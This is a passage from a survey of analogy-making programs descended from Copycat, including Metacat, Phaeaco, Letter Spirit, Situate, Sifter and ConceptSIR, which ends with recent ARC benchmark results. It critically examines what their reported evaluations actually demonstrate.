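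Suppressing a theme is a more precise remedy than raising the temperature, but it only steers the program away from that theme. The codelets still have to find an alternative, and the choice of theme is partly random.

In another run, this choice did not help. Metacat had to change *abbbc* in the way that *eqe* had changed to *qeq*. It described the change as a swap of letters, which makes no sense for a string with three different letters, and it repeated this failure for thousands of codelets. One attempt to escape suppressed two themes that together ruled out every possible new bridge. Eventually a watching codelet found that the escape attempts had become repetitive, and the program stopped with the message "Excuse me—I think I'll go get some more punch". It already had a more literal rule that would have given *qeeeq*, but it strongly favoured the abstract one.

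### Comparing two answers

When Metacat finds an answer, it stores the rule and the main themes behind it. A person can also supply an answer, and the program then looks for a reading of the strings that justifies it. Marshall wanted this ability because people who would never think of *mrrjjjj* themselves easily understand it once they see it.

The stored descriptions allow the program to compare answers. Here are three answers to the *xyz* problem:

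| Answer | How *xyz* corresponds to *abc* | How *c* changes to *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *wyz* | As a mirror image, with *a* matched to *z* | It becomes its successor |
| *xyd* | In the same direction | It becomes the letter *d* |
| *dyz* | As a mirror image, with *a* matched to *z* | It becomes the letter *d* |

Metacat rates *dyz* below *xyd* because *dyz* combines an abstract match between the strings with a literal reading of the change. Copycat could give each answer a temperature but could not explain it.

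Metacat can also distinguish two analogies that produce the same string. If *rst* changes to *rsu*, *xyz* can again become *wyz*, but there is less reason to treat *xyz* as a mirror image because *r* is not at the beginning of the alphabet. Metacat's stored description of this answer lacks the theme that links the two ends of the alphabet.

Metacat prints its comparisons in chatty English, which makes it look more capable than it is. Marshall wrote the sentences as templates and warns that the program has no linguistic ability. Its comparisons depend on whether it has stored the right themes, and sometimes it has not. In one pair of runs, Metacat justified *ijll* and *hjkk*, the two answers that Hofstadter and Mitchell used to explain slippage, and then judged them "essentially the same". The run for *hjkk* had ended before the theme for opposite positions could overtake the theme for identical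 ones, so the program had stored a misleading description.

In another pair of runs, Metacat rated *yyz* above *wyz*. By chance, it had detected the symmetry between *a* and *z* only in the run that produced *yyz*, and it treats answers with more themes as richer. Copycat's cruder measure does better here, with an average final temperature of 14 for *wyz* and 44 for *yyz*.

Metacat also drops Copycat's limit of one changed letter in the example, and as a result it produces many bizarre rules that fit the change. When *eeqee* changes to *qeeq*, it can find the natural rule, which is to swap the groups' letters and lengths, but it also produces rules that swap some properties and change others one by one. Marshall calls this a serious shortcoming, since most of the bizarre rules would never occur to a person.

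Metacat also makes limited use of its memory. The program looks for similar past answers only after it has found a new one, so an old answer can prompt a comment but does not lead the program to interpret the next problem in a similar way. Burns and Schreiner's students, by contrast, do seem to have carried an interpretation from one problem to the next. Each search also compares the new answer with every stored one, which Marshall says would not work for a large memory.

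Marshall chose his main sample runs to show what the program does well and described its failures separately. The successful runs show that a program can detect and escape its own loops using the same kind of codelets it uses on letters, but not how often it succeeds. After at least a decade of work on programs that observe their own behaviour, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition described itself as "still only at the very beginning".

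### Phaeaco: from pixels to Bongard problems

Copycat receives its letters ready-made, so it never has to work out where one object ends and another begins. Foundalis (2006), in *Phaeaco*, describes a program that has to do this. Its input is the 12 boxes of a Bongard problem, each with 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The program turns the pixels into a description in several overlapping stages:

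1. It samples pixels in random order and finds those that lie along the middle of a stroke.
2. As soon as three or more of these points roughly line up, it proposes a line. Most of the early lines are wrong. Each has an activation that decays unless more points support it, so the wrong ones disappear.
3. It looks for places where lines meet, and joins the lines into chains. A chain of short lines that meet at wide angles may turn out to be a curve.
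4. It passes the lines, curves and dots to a Workspace, where codelets add properties such as texture, slope, area and number.

Codelets can start work on the first few lines while the program is still processing the rest of the image. They can also add elements that aren't in the drawing, such as a figure's convex hull, the shape an elastic band would take if stretched around it. Any gap between the figure and its hull shows that the figure has a dent, the feature that distinguishes the two sides of problem 4.

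Phaeaco forms patterns by comparing these descriptions. It adds up the differences between two figures, feature by feature, and groups the figures if they are similar enough. The group's pattern stores an average and a spread for each feature, and later examples update both. Unlike Copycat, Phaeaco can keep a pattern in long-term memory as a new concept, such as "triangle". But a person still chose the features Phaeaco builds its patterns from, and Foundalis programmed the recognition of circles and ellipses directly.

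To solve a problem, the program first gives equal time to all 12 boxes and builds one pattern for each side. In problem 2, the figures on the left are large and those on the right are small. Suppose the figures on the left have an average area of 2,200 pixels with a spread of 280, and those on the right average 300 with a spread of 60. A standard statistical test would find a clear difference, which suggests that size might be the answer. The program then checks whether every figure on the left is larger than the largest one on the right.

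If comparing the two patterns does not produce an answer, Phaeaco examines boxes individually. It checks any proposed solution against all 12.

### Phaeaco's results and the comparison with students

Foundalis describes Phaeaco solving at least 14 of Bongard's original 100 problems. RF4, a program that Saito and Nakano published in 1993, reportedly solved 41 of them within a few seconds each, but it did not process pictures. Someone first had to translate each box into a logical formula.

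Foundalis uses problem 85 to explain why this matters. The solution depends on the number of lines, and one of the boxes contains a triangle. The program may miss the solution if the formula describes the figure only as a triangle, but a person who mentions three lines in the formula has given the solution away. Hofstadter's group made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine. Foundalis also imagines a program that stores the answers to all 100 problems in a table. It would get a perfect score if a person told it the number of each problem, so the number of problems solved means little unless we know how much work people did beforehand.

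For a comparison with people, Foundalis tested 31 students at Indiana University, none of them studying mathematics, computer science or a related subject. They had an hour to work through Bongard's 100 problems after a few for practice, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. Fourteen of them got to the end before their time ran out. These are the results for five of the problems that Phaeaco can solve:

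| Problem | What separates the two sides | Students who solved it | Phaeaco's successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty boxes or boxes with a figure | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Outlined or filled figures | 100% | 98% |
| 85 | Number of lines | 90% | 94% |
| 4 | Figures without or with dents | 16% | 20% |
| 56 | Whether all objects in a box have the same texture | 71% | 20% |

The students' and Phaeaco's results are close in the first four rows, which include one problem that both found hard. Foundalis says that the program does nearly as well as people on the puzzles it solves. But this comparison leaves out most of Bongard's collection, and a program that solves only the problems its designer prepared it for could pass the same test. Foundalis also says that close matches do not show that the human mind has an architecture like Phaeaco's.

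The solution to Problem 56 is fairly abstract, since the shared texture may be "filled" in one box and "outlined" in another. Phaeaco often reaches this idea but still fails, because it then misreads a detail in one of the 12 boxes and rejects the idea. Foundalis learned of the mismatch only after testing the students and did not adjust the program to remove it, which makes his other figures somewhat more credible.

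The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition says that Phaeaco sometimes does well and sometimes ends up "flopping hilariously". The problems it solves mostly depend on one property, such as size, texture or number. Foundalis estimates that about 44 per cent of all Bongard problems depend on a difference in the value of some feature, so the program leaves many unsolved. He lists several things it cannot do, including combining several properties in one solution, ignoring irrelevant detail and separating a figure from its background.

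### Letter Spirit: an alphabet from a few letters

A person gives Letter Spirit one or more lowercase letters in some style, and the program has to draw the rest of the alphabet in the same style. It forms each letter by choosing from 56 short line segments on a small grid, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, different shapes. Very few of these would be readable letters, and fewer still would match the style of the letters supplied.

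The task combines two kinds of sameness, what every *a* shares with every other *a* in any typeface and what all 26 letters of one typeface share with each other. These demands can conflict. If the first few letters contain no horizontal lines, for example, the program has to find a *t* that fits the style and is still readable as a *t*, even though a *t* normally needs a crossbar.

Gary McGraw built the part that recognises letters, and John Rehling extended it into a program that designs them. In Rehling's version, as Marshall describes it, three modules work in a loop:

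1. The Examiner assigns a shape to one of the 26 letters.
2. The Adjudicator judges how well the shape fits that letter, and picks out the most noticeable features of its style. The program stores these in a Thematic Focus, which resembles Metacat's Themespace.
3. The Drafter uses the stored features to draw a different letter.
4. The new letter goes back to the Examiner and the Adjudicator. They judge both its category and its style, and the program may then revise it.

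A newly drawn letter can also reveal a stylistic feature that was unclear in the original ones, and this feature then influences later letters. Marshall considers this cycle of making, judging and revising essential to creative design. Letter Spirit and Metacat have similar solutions despite their different starting points, which suggests that the need for self-evaluation is not limited to letter-string puzzles.

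Each letter has an intended category, so one can test the recogniser fairly simply by showing it letters in unfamiliar styles and counting how many it names correctly. Style has no such correct answer, so during a run the program relies on its own Adjudicator to assess what it draws. If the Adjudicator does not account for something that people find important, the Drafter can produce an alphabet that scores well but looks inconsistent. The program's scores can guide its revisions, but they are not independent evidence of quality. To get independent evidence, one could mix letters from several of the program's alphabets and ask people to name each letter and sort the letters by style.

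### Sequences, sums, table settings and melodies

Seek-Whence, which Marsha Meredith developed with Hofstadter from 1981 to 1986, extends number sequences received one term at a time. Its main new feature was that it could revise a pattern when the next term did not fit. After 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, it might treat the sequence as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a 2 before each, and predict a 3. The next term is instead another 2, and as more terms arrive, the program can regroup them as 2-1-2, 2-2-2, 2-3-2, with each whole number between a pair of 2s. It does this without any knowledge of addition or subtraction. It also has no model of how concepts relate to one another, a subject that became the main focus of Copycat.

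Numbo, which Daniel Defays built in 1987, plays a game of combining five given numbers to reach a target. To make 114 from 11, 20, 7, 1 and 6, for example, a player can multiply 20 by 6, subtract 7 and add 1. Someone who knows that 20 times 6 is 120 may notice at once that this is close to 114. Numbo's new element was a network of such familiar number facts, which it uses to suggest promising steps so that it does not have to try every combination. A program that checked every combination would play more reliably, but Numbo models how people might approach the game.

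In Robert French's Tabletop, two people sit on opposite sides of a table set with cups, glasses and cutlery. One touches an object, and the program has to "do the same thing" from the other side. If the first person touches a fork and there is no fork on the program's side, it may touch a spoon, because the two concepts are close. Tabletop added two-dimensional space to Copycat's design, so an object's neighbours and position also affect the choice. By moving a few objects, French could change how much an object's type mattered relative to its position, and so create families of related problems, much like Hofstadter's variations on *abc*.

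Between 2003 and 2009, Abhijit Mahabal returned to number sequences with Seqsee. The program can extend 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, in which each section repeats the previous one and adds a longer run. People often begin by mistakenly grouping the first three 1s, and Seqsee does the same before correcting itself. Its new mechanism is a long-term memory organised by category, which helps it find the pattern in a sequence more quickly if it has already worked on similar ones. This gives it some of the carry-over between problems that Copycat lacks.

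Musicat, which Eric Nichols began in 2004, models a person listening to a melody. It receives the notes one at a time in symbolic form, as in sheet music. As the melody goes on, it groups neighbouring notes, combines the groups into larger ones, forms expectations about what will follow and finds analogies between passages. Its result is this changing set of structures, whereas the earlier programs work towards an answer. No single set is correct, so evaluating Musicat means comparing its groups with those that listeners report.

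### What carried over from one domain to another

All these programs build descriptions through many small steps with an element of chance. The rest of each program depends much more on its domain:

| Program | Shared design | What its designers wrote for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Metacat | All of Copycat's main parts | More general rules, themes, the record of events and the memory for answers |
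| Phaeaco | Codelets and a network of concepts with spreading activation | Image processing, visual features, pattern formation and long-term memory |
| Letter Spirit | Codelets and flexible concepts | Letter categories, features of style, and modules for recognising, judging and drawing |
| Tabletop | Codelets, a network of concepts and temperature | Concepts for table objects, spatial grouping and a different temperature calculation |
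| Numbo | Codelets and a network of concepts | Number facts and arithmetic operations |
| Seek-Whence | Gradual building and regrouping of structures | Number patterns, prediction and revision |
| Seqsee | Codelets and concepts that depend on context | Number categories, expectations and long-term memory |
| Musicat | Gradual building of groups and analogies | Musical groupings, expectations and note-by-note timing |

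Later projects inherited mostly a design from earlier ones. The programs are separate pieces of software written in several languages, including Lisp and Scheme for the earlier ones, C++ for Phaeaco, Perl for Seqsee and C# for Musicat. No program in the table can switch from letter strings to Bongard problems or melodies.

A skilled programmer can adapt the architecture to very different material, so its success does not depend on the alphabet being so simple and regular. This adaptability is much weaker evidence for a general mechanism of thought, because in each domain a person chose which features and relations the program could use. Those choices may account for much of the success. One could test this by keeping Phaeaco's visual features and replacing its random codelets with an orderly search. If the new version solved the same problems, the features would explain most of Phaeaco's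 success.

A better sign of generality would be a program that gains abilities nobody wrote for it. Foundalis reports that after he added what Phaeaco needed for problem 56, in which the objects in a box share a texture, it could also solve problem 39, in which they share a slope, and problem 22, in which they share a size, without any more code. He regards this as a landmark, but says it was the only such case he observed, because Bongard seldom used one idea in more than two or three problems. If so, most new problems would require more programming. Situate, a later program that recognises situations in photographs, and other recent systems avoid some of this work by learning parts that the earlier designers had to write by hand.

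## Rebuilding the architecture with learned vision, software tools and language models

Three later systems explicitly modeled on Copycat are attempts to replace some of its hand-written parts. Situate, which Mitchell and her students built at Portland State University, looks for situations such as "walking the dog" in photographs. *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) describes Sifter, which edits computer programs by analogy. *ARCANA* introduces a new set of puzzles and ConceptSIR, which uses language models to solve grid puzzles like those in ARC.

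| Part of Copycat | Situate | Sifter | ConceptSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipnet | A learned model of how objects are arranged | A count of shared facts | A language model's general knowledge |
| Codelets | Agents that suggest or improve boxes around objects | Rules that add facts | Complete programs |
| Temperature | A fixed share of random guesses | None | None |
| Slippage | None | A proposed rule for matching different relations | A prompt for related concepts |

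A good result from one of these systems supports Copycat's ideas only if it depends on something the system took from Copycat.

### Situate: finding a dog walk in a photograph

Quinn, Rhodes and Mitchell (2016), in *Active Object Localization in Visual Situations*, wanted a program that could recognise unusual dog walks. Most people would still call a scene a dog walk if the person is on a bicycle, there are several dogs, the leash is missing or one dog is leading another. The program would recognise these cases by letting concepts slip, and would explain which ones had slipped. By 2016 they had built only one part of this plan, a search for the walker, the dog and the leash. An "oracle" that had the right answers scored each guess, so that they could test the search separately from the object recognition.

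Quinn, Conser and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Image Retrieval via Active Grounding of Visual Situations*, replaced the oracle with learned models. They trained Situate on 400 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the three objects. From these, it learned to estimate how well a box fits an object, to improve a rough box, and to predict how the positions, sizes and shapes of the three boxes vary together. Situate also uses Faster-RCNN, a standard object detector, which suggests boxes before the search begins. The search then goes as follows:

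1. The program fills a pool with 30 agents that suggest the detector's best boxes, ten for each kind of object, and 30 "explorers".
2. It draws one agent at random, runs it and removes it. An explorer picks a kind of object and tries a box where the program currently expects one. A new explorer then takes its place in the pool.
3. The program scores the box on how much its contents look like the object and on how well it fits with the objects found so far.
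4. A promising box leads to a "refiner", an agent that tries to improve it. If the score is high enough, the program records a detection, which a better one can replace later.
5. Each detection changes where the program expects the other objects to be.
6. The search ends when the program has settled on all three objects or has run 300 agents.

The learned arrangement is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve over many quantities at once. Here is an illustration with only the horizontal positions of the walker and the dog, measured from 0 at the left edge of the photograph to 1 at the right. Suppose both positions average 0.5 with a spread of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the program finds the walker at 0.8, then

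expected position of the dog = 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.74

spread = 0.2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.12

The program now looks for the dog mainly towards the right of the photograph, in a narrower region than before. This resembles the way an active concept in Copycat directs codelets, but it changes where the program looks, not which concepts count as similar.

In one run that Quinn and colleagues describe, the detector's most confident box for the walker contained the wrong person. Situate accepted that box at step 3 and found the dog at step 5, but the dog was not where that person's dog should have been. An explorer later tried another person, who fitted the dog's position better and replaced the first. The positions of the dog and the new walker then helped the program replace a false leash with the real one, which was small and hard to see.

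At the end of a run, Situate combines the scores of the three objects, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, into a score for the whole photograph:

score = ∛((*s*₁ + 0.01) × (*s*₂ + 0.01) × (*s*₃ + 0.01))

One weak object lowers this score a good deal. Object scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give a result of 0.42, although their ordinary average is 0.57. If the program cannot find one of the objects, the photograph gets the minimum score of 0.01. A dog walk without a leash therefore gets the lowest possible score, unless the program mistakes something else for a leash. This is the opposite of the flexibility the project aimed for, and Quinn and colleagues leave slippage to future work.

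### How much the learned arrangement helps

To test Situate, Quinn and colleagues used 100 new photographs of dog walks and 400 other photographs, some of which showed people with dogs in other situations. They placed each dog walk by itself among the 400 and checked whether the program ranked it near the top. The table gives the percentage of dog walks that reached the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100:

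| Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situate | 37 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 93 |
| Situate without the learned arrangement | 29 | 44 | 54 | 65 | 79 |
| Faster-RCNN alone | 24 | 28 | 38 | 54 | 91 |
| IRSG | 24 | 27 | 37 | 55 | 87 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows Situate without the learned arrangement, the part based on the borrowed idea. For the top 10, the full version of Situate beats Faster-RCNN by 27 percentage points. The version without the learned arrangement beats it by 16, presumably because of its separate object models and its refiners. The learned arrangement adds the other 11. Situate's result varied by only about 4 points between runs, so that gain is real, but it is less than half of the total.

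*Active Grounding of Visual Situations*, an unpublished draft by Quinn, Conser and colleagues, describes a version of Situate that did not receive the detector's suggestions and could run up to 1,000 agents. In that version, 57 per cent of dog walks reached the top 10 with the learned arrangement and 30 per cent without it. The arrangement thus added 27 percentage points when the program had to find the objects by itself, and 11 when a good detector had already suggested where they were. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ in other ways too, but it suggests that this kind of guided search matters less as object detectors improve.

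Like Situate, IRSG ("Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs") has a learned model of relationships, but it scores every pair of candidate boxes, whereas Situate searches step by step. Mitchell's group later found that IRSG's relationship model contributes almost nothing. In *Revisiting Visual Grounding*, Conser, Watson and colleagues (2019) ran IRSG on 150 descriptions such as "man on bench" and compared it with a method that looked only for the objects. The two did almost equally well, both on this set and on seven descriptions for which the group had corrected the labels and avoided the original set's ambiguities. Beating IRSG therefore does not show that a step-by-step search is better than an exhaustive one that makes good use of relationships.

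Conser and colleagues also found that many test photographs contained only one man and one bench, so a program could find the right pair without checking whether the man was on the bench. Many of the dog-walking photographs include other people, which reduces this problem. But members of the group took all the dog-walking photographs, while the other 400 came from a public collection, and a program might rely on some difference between the two sources. The draft reports a partial check with 145 dog-walking photographs that researchers at Stanford had collected online. Situate placed 60 per cent of these in the top 10 and 21 per cent first, while Faster-RCNN placed 37 per cent in the top 10 and 28 per cent first.

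Situate also lacks temperature. In the draft version, an explorer ignores the learned arrangement half the time and looks anywhere in the photograph, regardless of how the search is going. Quinn and colleagues consider a temperature mechanism essential, and they show a failure it might have prevented. Situate chose the wrong person as the walker, so it looked for the dog and the leash in the wrong places and found neither. Faster-RCNN chose the same wrong person but found both, because its mistake did not affect the rest of its search.

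The results support the idea that what a program has already found should guide where it looks next. Copycat was one source of this idea, but researchers in robotics and computer vision had also built systems that search this way. The results come from a single situation and do not test the Slipnet or slippage. The project's web page, *Active situation detection in images*, calls the published code preliminary.

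### Sifter: program edits as letter-string problems

Sotoudeh and Thakur, at the University of California, Davis, planned to adapt an existing version of Copycat to source code. They dropped the plan when they found special checks for letters throughout the program. Even adding capital letters meant changing almost every file. The problem lay more in Copycat's code than in its theory, but it shows how far the program was from being a general tool.

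Sifter treats a piece of code before and after an edit like the two strings *abc* and *abd*. In one example, a programmer is moving to a new version of a camera library. The functions in the new version no longer need to be told the resolution, and they report errors with different numbers. The programmer has updated the code for video and audio, and wants Sifter to do the same for single frames:

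| Function | Old error number | New error number |
|---|---|---|
| Record video | −1 | −4 |
| Record audio | −5 | −2 |
| Record a frame | −3 | ? |

This has the form "*abc* changes to *abd* and *efg* changes to *efh*; what does *ijk* change to?" But the missing number can't be derived from −4 and −2 alone. Sifter also receives the documentation for both versions of the library. The analogy it finds includes looking up the new number there, which gives −6.

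Sifter stores everything it knows as small facts in a network. The fact that *b* follows *a* in the alphabet, for example, has its own node, which is linked to *a* as the predecessor and to *b* as the successor. To compare *ab* with *ef*, Sifter can go through these steps:

1. One rule adds the fact that *b* is the successor of *a*, and another adds the same fact about *f* and *e*.
2. A third rule finds that *a* and *e* are both on the left of a neighbouring letter. It creates an abstract node that stands for both.
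3. Another rule moves from *a* to its neighbour *b* and from *e* to its neighbour *f*, and creates an abstract node for that pair.
4. Further rules attach the shared facts to the abstract nodes. The result is a general description, "a letter followed by its successor", that fits both strings.

To complete an analogy, Sifter creates whatever is missing from the general description, which in the programming examples is the new code. If a step leads to a contradiction, such as a symbol that is both *a* and *b*, Sifter undoes the step and tries another. Copycat instead relies on chance and competition between structures to remove its mistakes.

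A simple measure of analogy strength replaces the Slipnet. An analogy is stronger if its two sides share more facts, and stronger still if it leads to a complete answer. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest giving some relations more weight than others, citing the Slipnet as an example. This weighting would cover the Slipnet's fixed conceptual depths but not anything that changes during a run.

They also propose a rule that matches two different relations, such as successor and predecessor, and makes the difference part of the analogy. Such a rule could connect *abc* with *gfe*, but it would also greatly increase the number of possible analogies, so they suggest using it only on small parts of a problem. Copycat handles the same difficulty by making a slippage unlikely until something in the strings favours it.

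Sifter's method of aligning two descriptions resembles that of the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) at least as much as Copycat's. Both Sifter and SME pair items that play the same role in the same relation, then follow the relation to pair more items. Unlike SME, Sifter can rewrite a description while comparing it, for instance by replacing a function call with the function's contents. But it still depends on the facts it receives. In another example, it learns to use a faster routine for multiplying matrices when one dimension is at least twice another. A separate program-analysis tool can supply the fact about the dimensions, but someone has to decide that it is worth including. Hofstadter's group had criticised SME for relying on this kind of help.

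Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a prototype on their three demonstrations: the camera library, the matrix routines, and matching functions in two command-line programs, bash and fish. The prototype found the analogies, but they give no success rate on other code and no measured comparison with another tool. They argue, without testing it, that Getafix, a tool that learns corrections from examples, could not have learned the matrix or camera edits because it uses only the structure of the code. The prototype has to load whole files at the start, which limits it to fairly small projects. Sifter shows that some programming tasks can be stated as analogies, but there is no measured gain to credit to Copycat.

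### ARCANA: grid puzzles based on everyday things

Mitchell next planned to apply the architecture to puzzles with official answers and many competing solvers. In a May 2023 project description, the Santa Fe Institute proposed to combine ideas from Copycat, Metacat and Situate and apply them to ARC, Bongard problems, letter strings and tasks closer to real life. It also proposed to compare the resulting system with deep learning and with systems that search for programs, a comparison that the work on Situate and Sifter lacked. The description contains no results.

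ConceptSIR comes from a different group, based in China, and applies Copycat's vocabulary to ARCANA, a new benchmark in the style of ARC. Each of ARCANA's 200 tasks gives three to five pairs of grids and one or two test grids, with a rule that imitates something familiar. In one task, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the number of water cells afterwards equals the combined number of ice and hot-water cells before. Other tasks involve clocks, pulleys, cats or beads on a string. The designers call this "far analogy" because the grid and the thing it imitates have little in common on the surface.

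The designers tested 80 undergraduates, with at least six people on each task and one answer allowed per person per task. Of the 1,659 answers, 58.35 per cent were exactly right, or 68.96 per cent if small slips such as a single miscoloured cell are allowed. At least two people solved 93.5 per cent of the tasks exactly. The hardest tasks are very obscure. One is based on Kepler's second law, that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and only one person in six solved it.

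The designers also tested four language models, all of which stronger ones have since superseded. Each model had 12 attempts at every task, six with the grids as numbers only and six with pictures as well and a hint to think of a real-world analogy:

| Solver | At least one of 12 attempts correct | Average for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 48.33% | 17.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.19% | 8.57% |
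| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.66% | 4.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.18% | 1.71% |
| Students | | 58.35% |

*ARCANA* mainly compares the students' score of 58.35 per cent with GPT 5.2's 48.33 per cent, but the model had 12 chances and each student had one. For single attempts, the gap is about 41 points instead of 10. However, the students always had pictures and up to five days to finish, while the designers left the models' reasoning effort at its default setting and counted failed responses as wrong. One of the designers marked all the answers by hand, but this matters little for the strict scores because they require every cell to match.

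It is less clear that the tasks measure analogy. Students who described a suitable analogy were more likely to have the right answer (correlation 0.39). But they were told to solve each task before describing what it reminded them of, so some may have thought of the analogy only after working out the rule. The models' results also suggest that finding the analogy is only part of the difficulty. Gemini named a suitable real-world counterpart for 183 of the 200 tasks and GPT 5.2 for only 159, yet GPT 5.2 solved far more. Gemini often seems to have identified what the picture was about but drawn the wrong answer.

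### ConceptSIR on one task

ConceptSIR stands for concept slippage, introspection and reflection. It uses Gemini 3 Pro to suggest analogies and check results, and GPT 5.2 to write programs. The task "bead_chain1", in which beads fall into a container, shows how the parts work together:

1. ConceptSIR shows Gemini a picture of the examples and asks what they look like in the real world. It asks four times, about the colours, the shapes, the change from input to output, and the picture as a whole.
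2. It gives the four suggestions back to Gemini with the "slippage" prompt, which asks it to combine them or "associate new concepts with these proposals". Gemini returns three analogies with a rule for each, including beads that fall into a container.
3. GPT 5.2 writes a program for each analogy. ConceptSIR runs the programs on the examples and compares their outputs with the correct grids.
4. The analogy says that beads fall but not how they come to rest. The "reflection" stage gives a model the cells that differ and asks what the idea is missing. The answer is that beads pile up, each taking its own place in the container like a car in a parking space.
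5. GPT 5.2 revises the programs. Within three rounds of revision, two of the three give the correct answer.

On its own, GPT 5.2 solved this task once in 12 attempts. It tended to describe the examples as flowers being moved to garden beds, which is not exactly wrong but makes it harder to think of falling and piling up.

The "introspection" stage matters more in another task, "candle1", which none of the four models had solved directly. One program reproduced all the examples but removed every candle from the test grid. A check against the examples alone would have accepted it. ConceptSIR also has a model check whether the test output looks consistent with the examples, without access to the answer. This check detected the missing candles, and a later program solved the task by making each candle burn down by a fixed number of cells.

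ConceptSIR checks the errors in its latest outputs, which is narrower than the self-watching in Metacat, which keeps a record of its own run and looks for repetition. In an early trial with GPT 5, an older model, ConceptSIR spent 15 rounds on the bead task changing the same places in the code and never produced the idea of beads piling up. Copycat gets stuck in a similar way when it keeps trying to find the successor of *z*. ConceptSIR's designers suggest adding an explicit memory later.

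### Where the nine solved tasks came from

The designers ran ConceptSIR on 17 tasks, which they chose at random but with a preference for ones that were hard for the models. All four models had failed on 10 of them, and GPT 5.2 had solved the other 7 in at least one of its 12 attempts. ConceptSIR solved those 7 and two new ones, "candle1" and "refraction2", so its total of 9 is only two more than GPT 5.2's.

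Even two newly solved tasks could be the result of trying again. Suppose GPT 5.2 had a 2 per cent chance of solving each of the 10 unsolved tasks on any one attempt. It would have a 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent, chance of failing a given task 12 times in a row. Another 12 attempts at each task would then solve about two of the 10 without any new method. Choosing tasks because a model has failed on them makes such improvements more likely.

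ConceptSIR had one run per task, but each run includes several analogies, several programs and up to five rounds of correction, so it isn't comparable to a single attempt by a model. On the bead task, ConceptSIR went through nine proposed solutions in two rounds. It could also run its programs on the examples and identify which cells were wrong, whereas the models on their own had to write out the final grid without feedback. It also combined two models with different strengths.

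Any of these advantages could explain the two extra tasks. Crediting slippage would require a baseline in which the same two models had the same number of calls, the ability to run programs and the same error reports, but not the prompts about concepts. The designers did not report such a baseline, and they did not remove the stages one at a time to measure how many tasks each helped solve. They support the value of each stage with individual cases like the beads and the candles, which show how a better analogy or a check can lead to a correct program, but not how often a plain request to try again would have done as well.

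### What a prompt for related concepts keeps of slippage

*ARCANA* describes slippage as "one activated concept causing another related concept". In Copycat, that is spreading activation. A slippage in Copycat treats one concept as the counterpart of another within a particular analogy, as when "leftmost" corresponds to "rightmost" in the answer *hjkk*. When Gemini suggests "refraction" after other ideas about light, it has found a better description of the whole puzzle, but it has not mapped a role in one situation to a different role in another.

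The prompt does keep an important part of the original idea. It includes the puzzle, so the concepts the model suggests depend on the context. The model can also draw on a huge range of concepts that nobody had to enter by hand, which removes one of Copycat's most serious limitations. For example, it can suggest beads piling up in a container, or the "successor of the successor" that the Slipnet lacks.

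ConceptSIR's prompt lacks Copycat's resistance to slippage. It requests new associations every time, whether or not the first idea was good. Pressure from the puzzle comes only afterwards, when a program fails on the examples. This is closer to generating many ideas and testing them than to Copycat's gradual reinterpretation. It may work better on grids, where a program can check each idea exactly, but it would be less help with *ijk*, where *ijd* also fits the example and the difficulty is knowing which answer people would prefer.

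In Copycat, one slippage makes others easier, and the prompt also has no explicit counterpart to this. A language model might do something similar internally. The designers assume that slippage happens there implicitly, but they did not measure it. One could test for the effect by giving a model puzzles that differ only in whether they suggest a first reversal, and checking whether the suggestion makes the model more likely to reverse other things.

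Replacing codelets with programs changes the architecture even more. A codelet takes one small step, whereas each program in ConceptSIR attempts a complete solution. Copycat can therefore break one bond and keep the rest of its description. If a ConceptSIR program finds the beads correctly but moves them wrongly, the system can keep the correct part only if a language model recognises it in the code and preserves it in the next version.

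## How the systems that solve ARC puzzles work, and what they share with Copycat

Many of the strongest solvers of ARC itself also write whole programs and test them on the examples, as ConceptSIR does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and a yearly competition, released its latest results on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent on a private set of puzzles. Three other teams passed 85 per cent, the target given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

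Machine scores on ARC-AGI-2 were close to zero as recently as May 2025. The table takes its early figure from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced this version, and its human figure from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field:

| Date | Solver | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, one of the two best language models tested | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.03% |
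| December 2026 | Chen's system, winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% |
| | People, average for one person | 60% |

The machine scores come from different hidden sets, but the rise is far too large for that to explain it. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so Chen's result did not depend on a company's data centre. Every puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, which the human average does not show. The Foundation is now retiring ARC-AGI-2 from its contests and developing ARC-AGI-4, which will require solvers to invent new ideas.

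### ARC-AGI-3 and what a model remembers

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take place on a 64 by 64 grid, and the player knows only which actions are allowed. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A system gets 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent.

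Large commercial models have scored higher, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model under two harnesses:

- The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,098.
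- The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, at a cost of $18,817.

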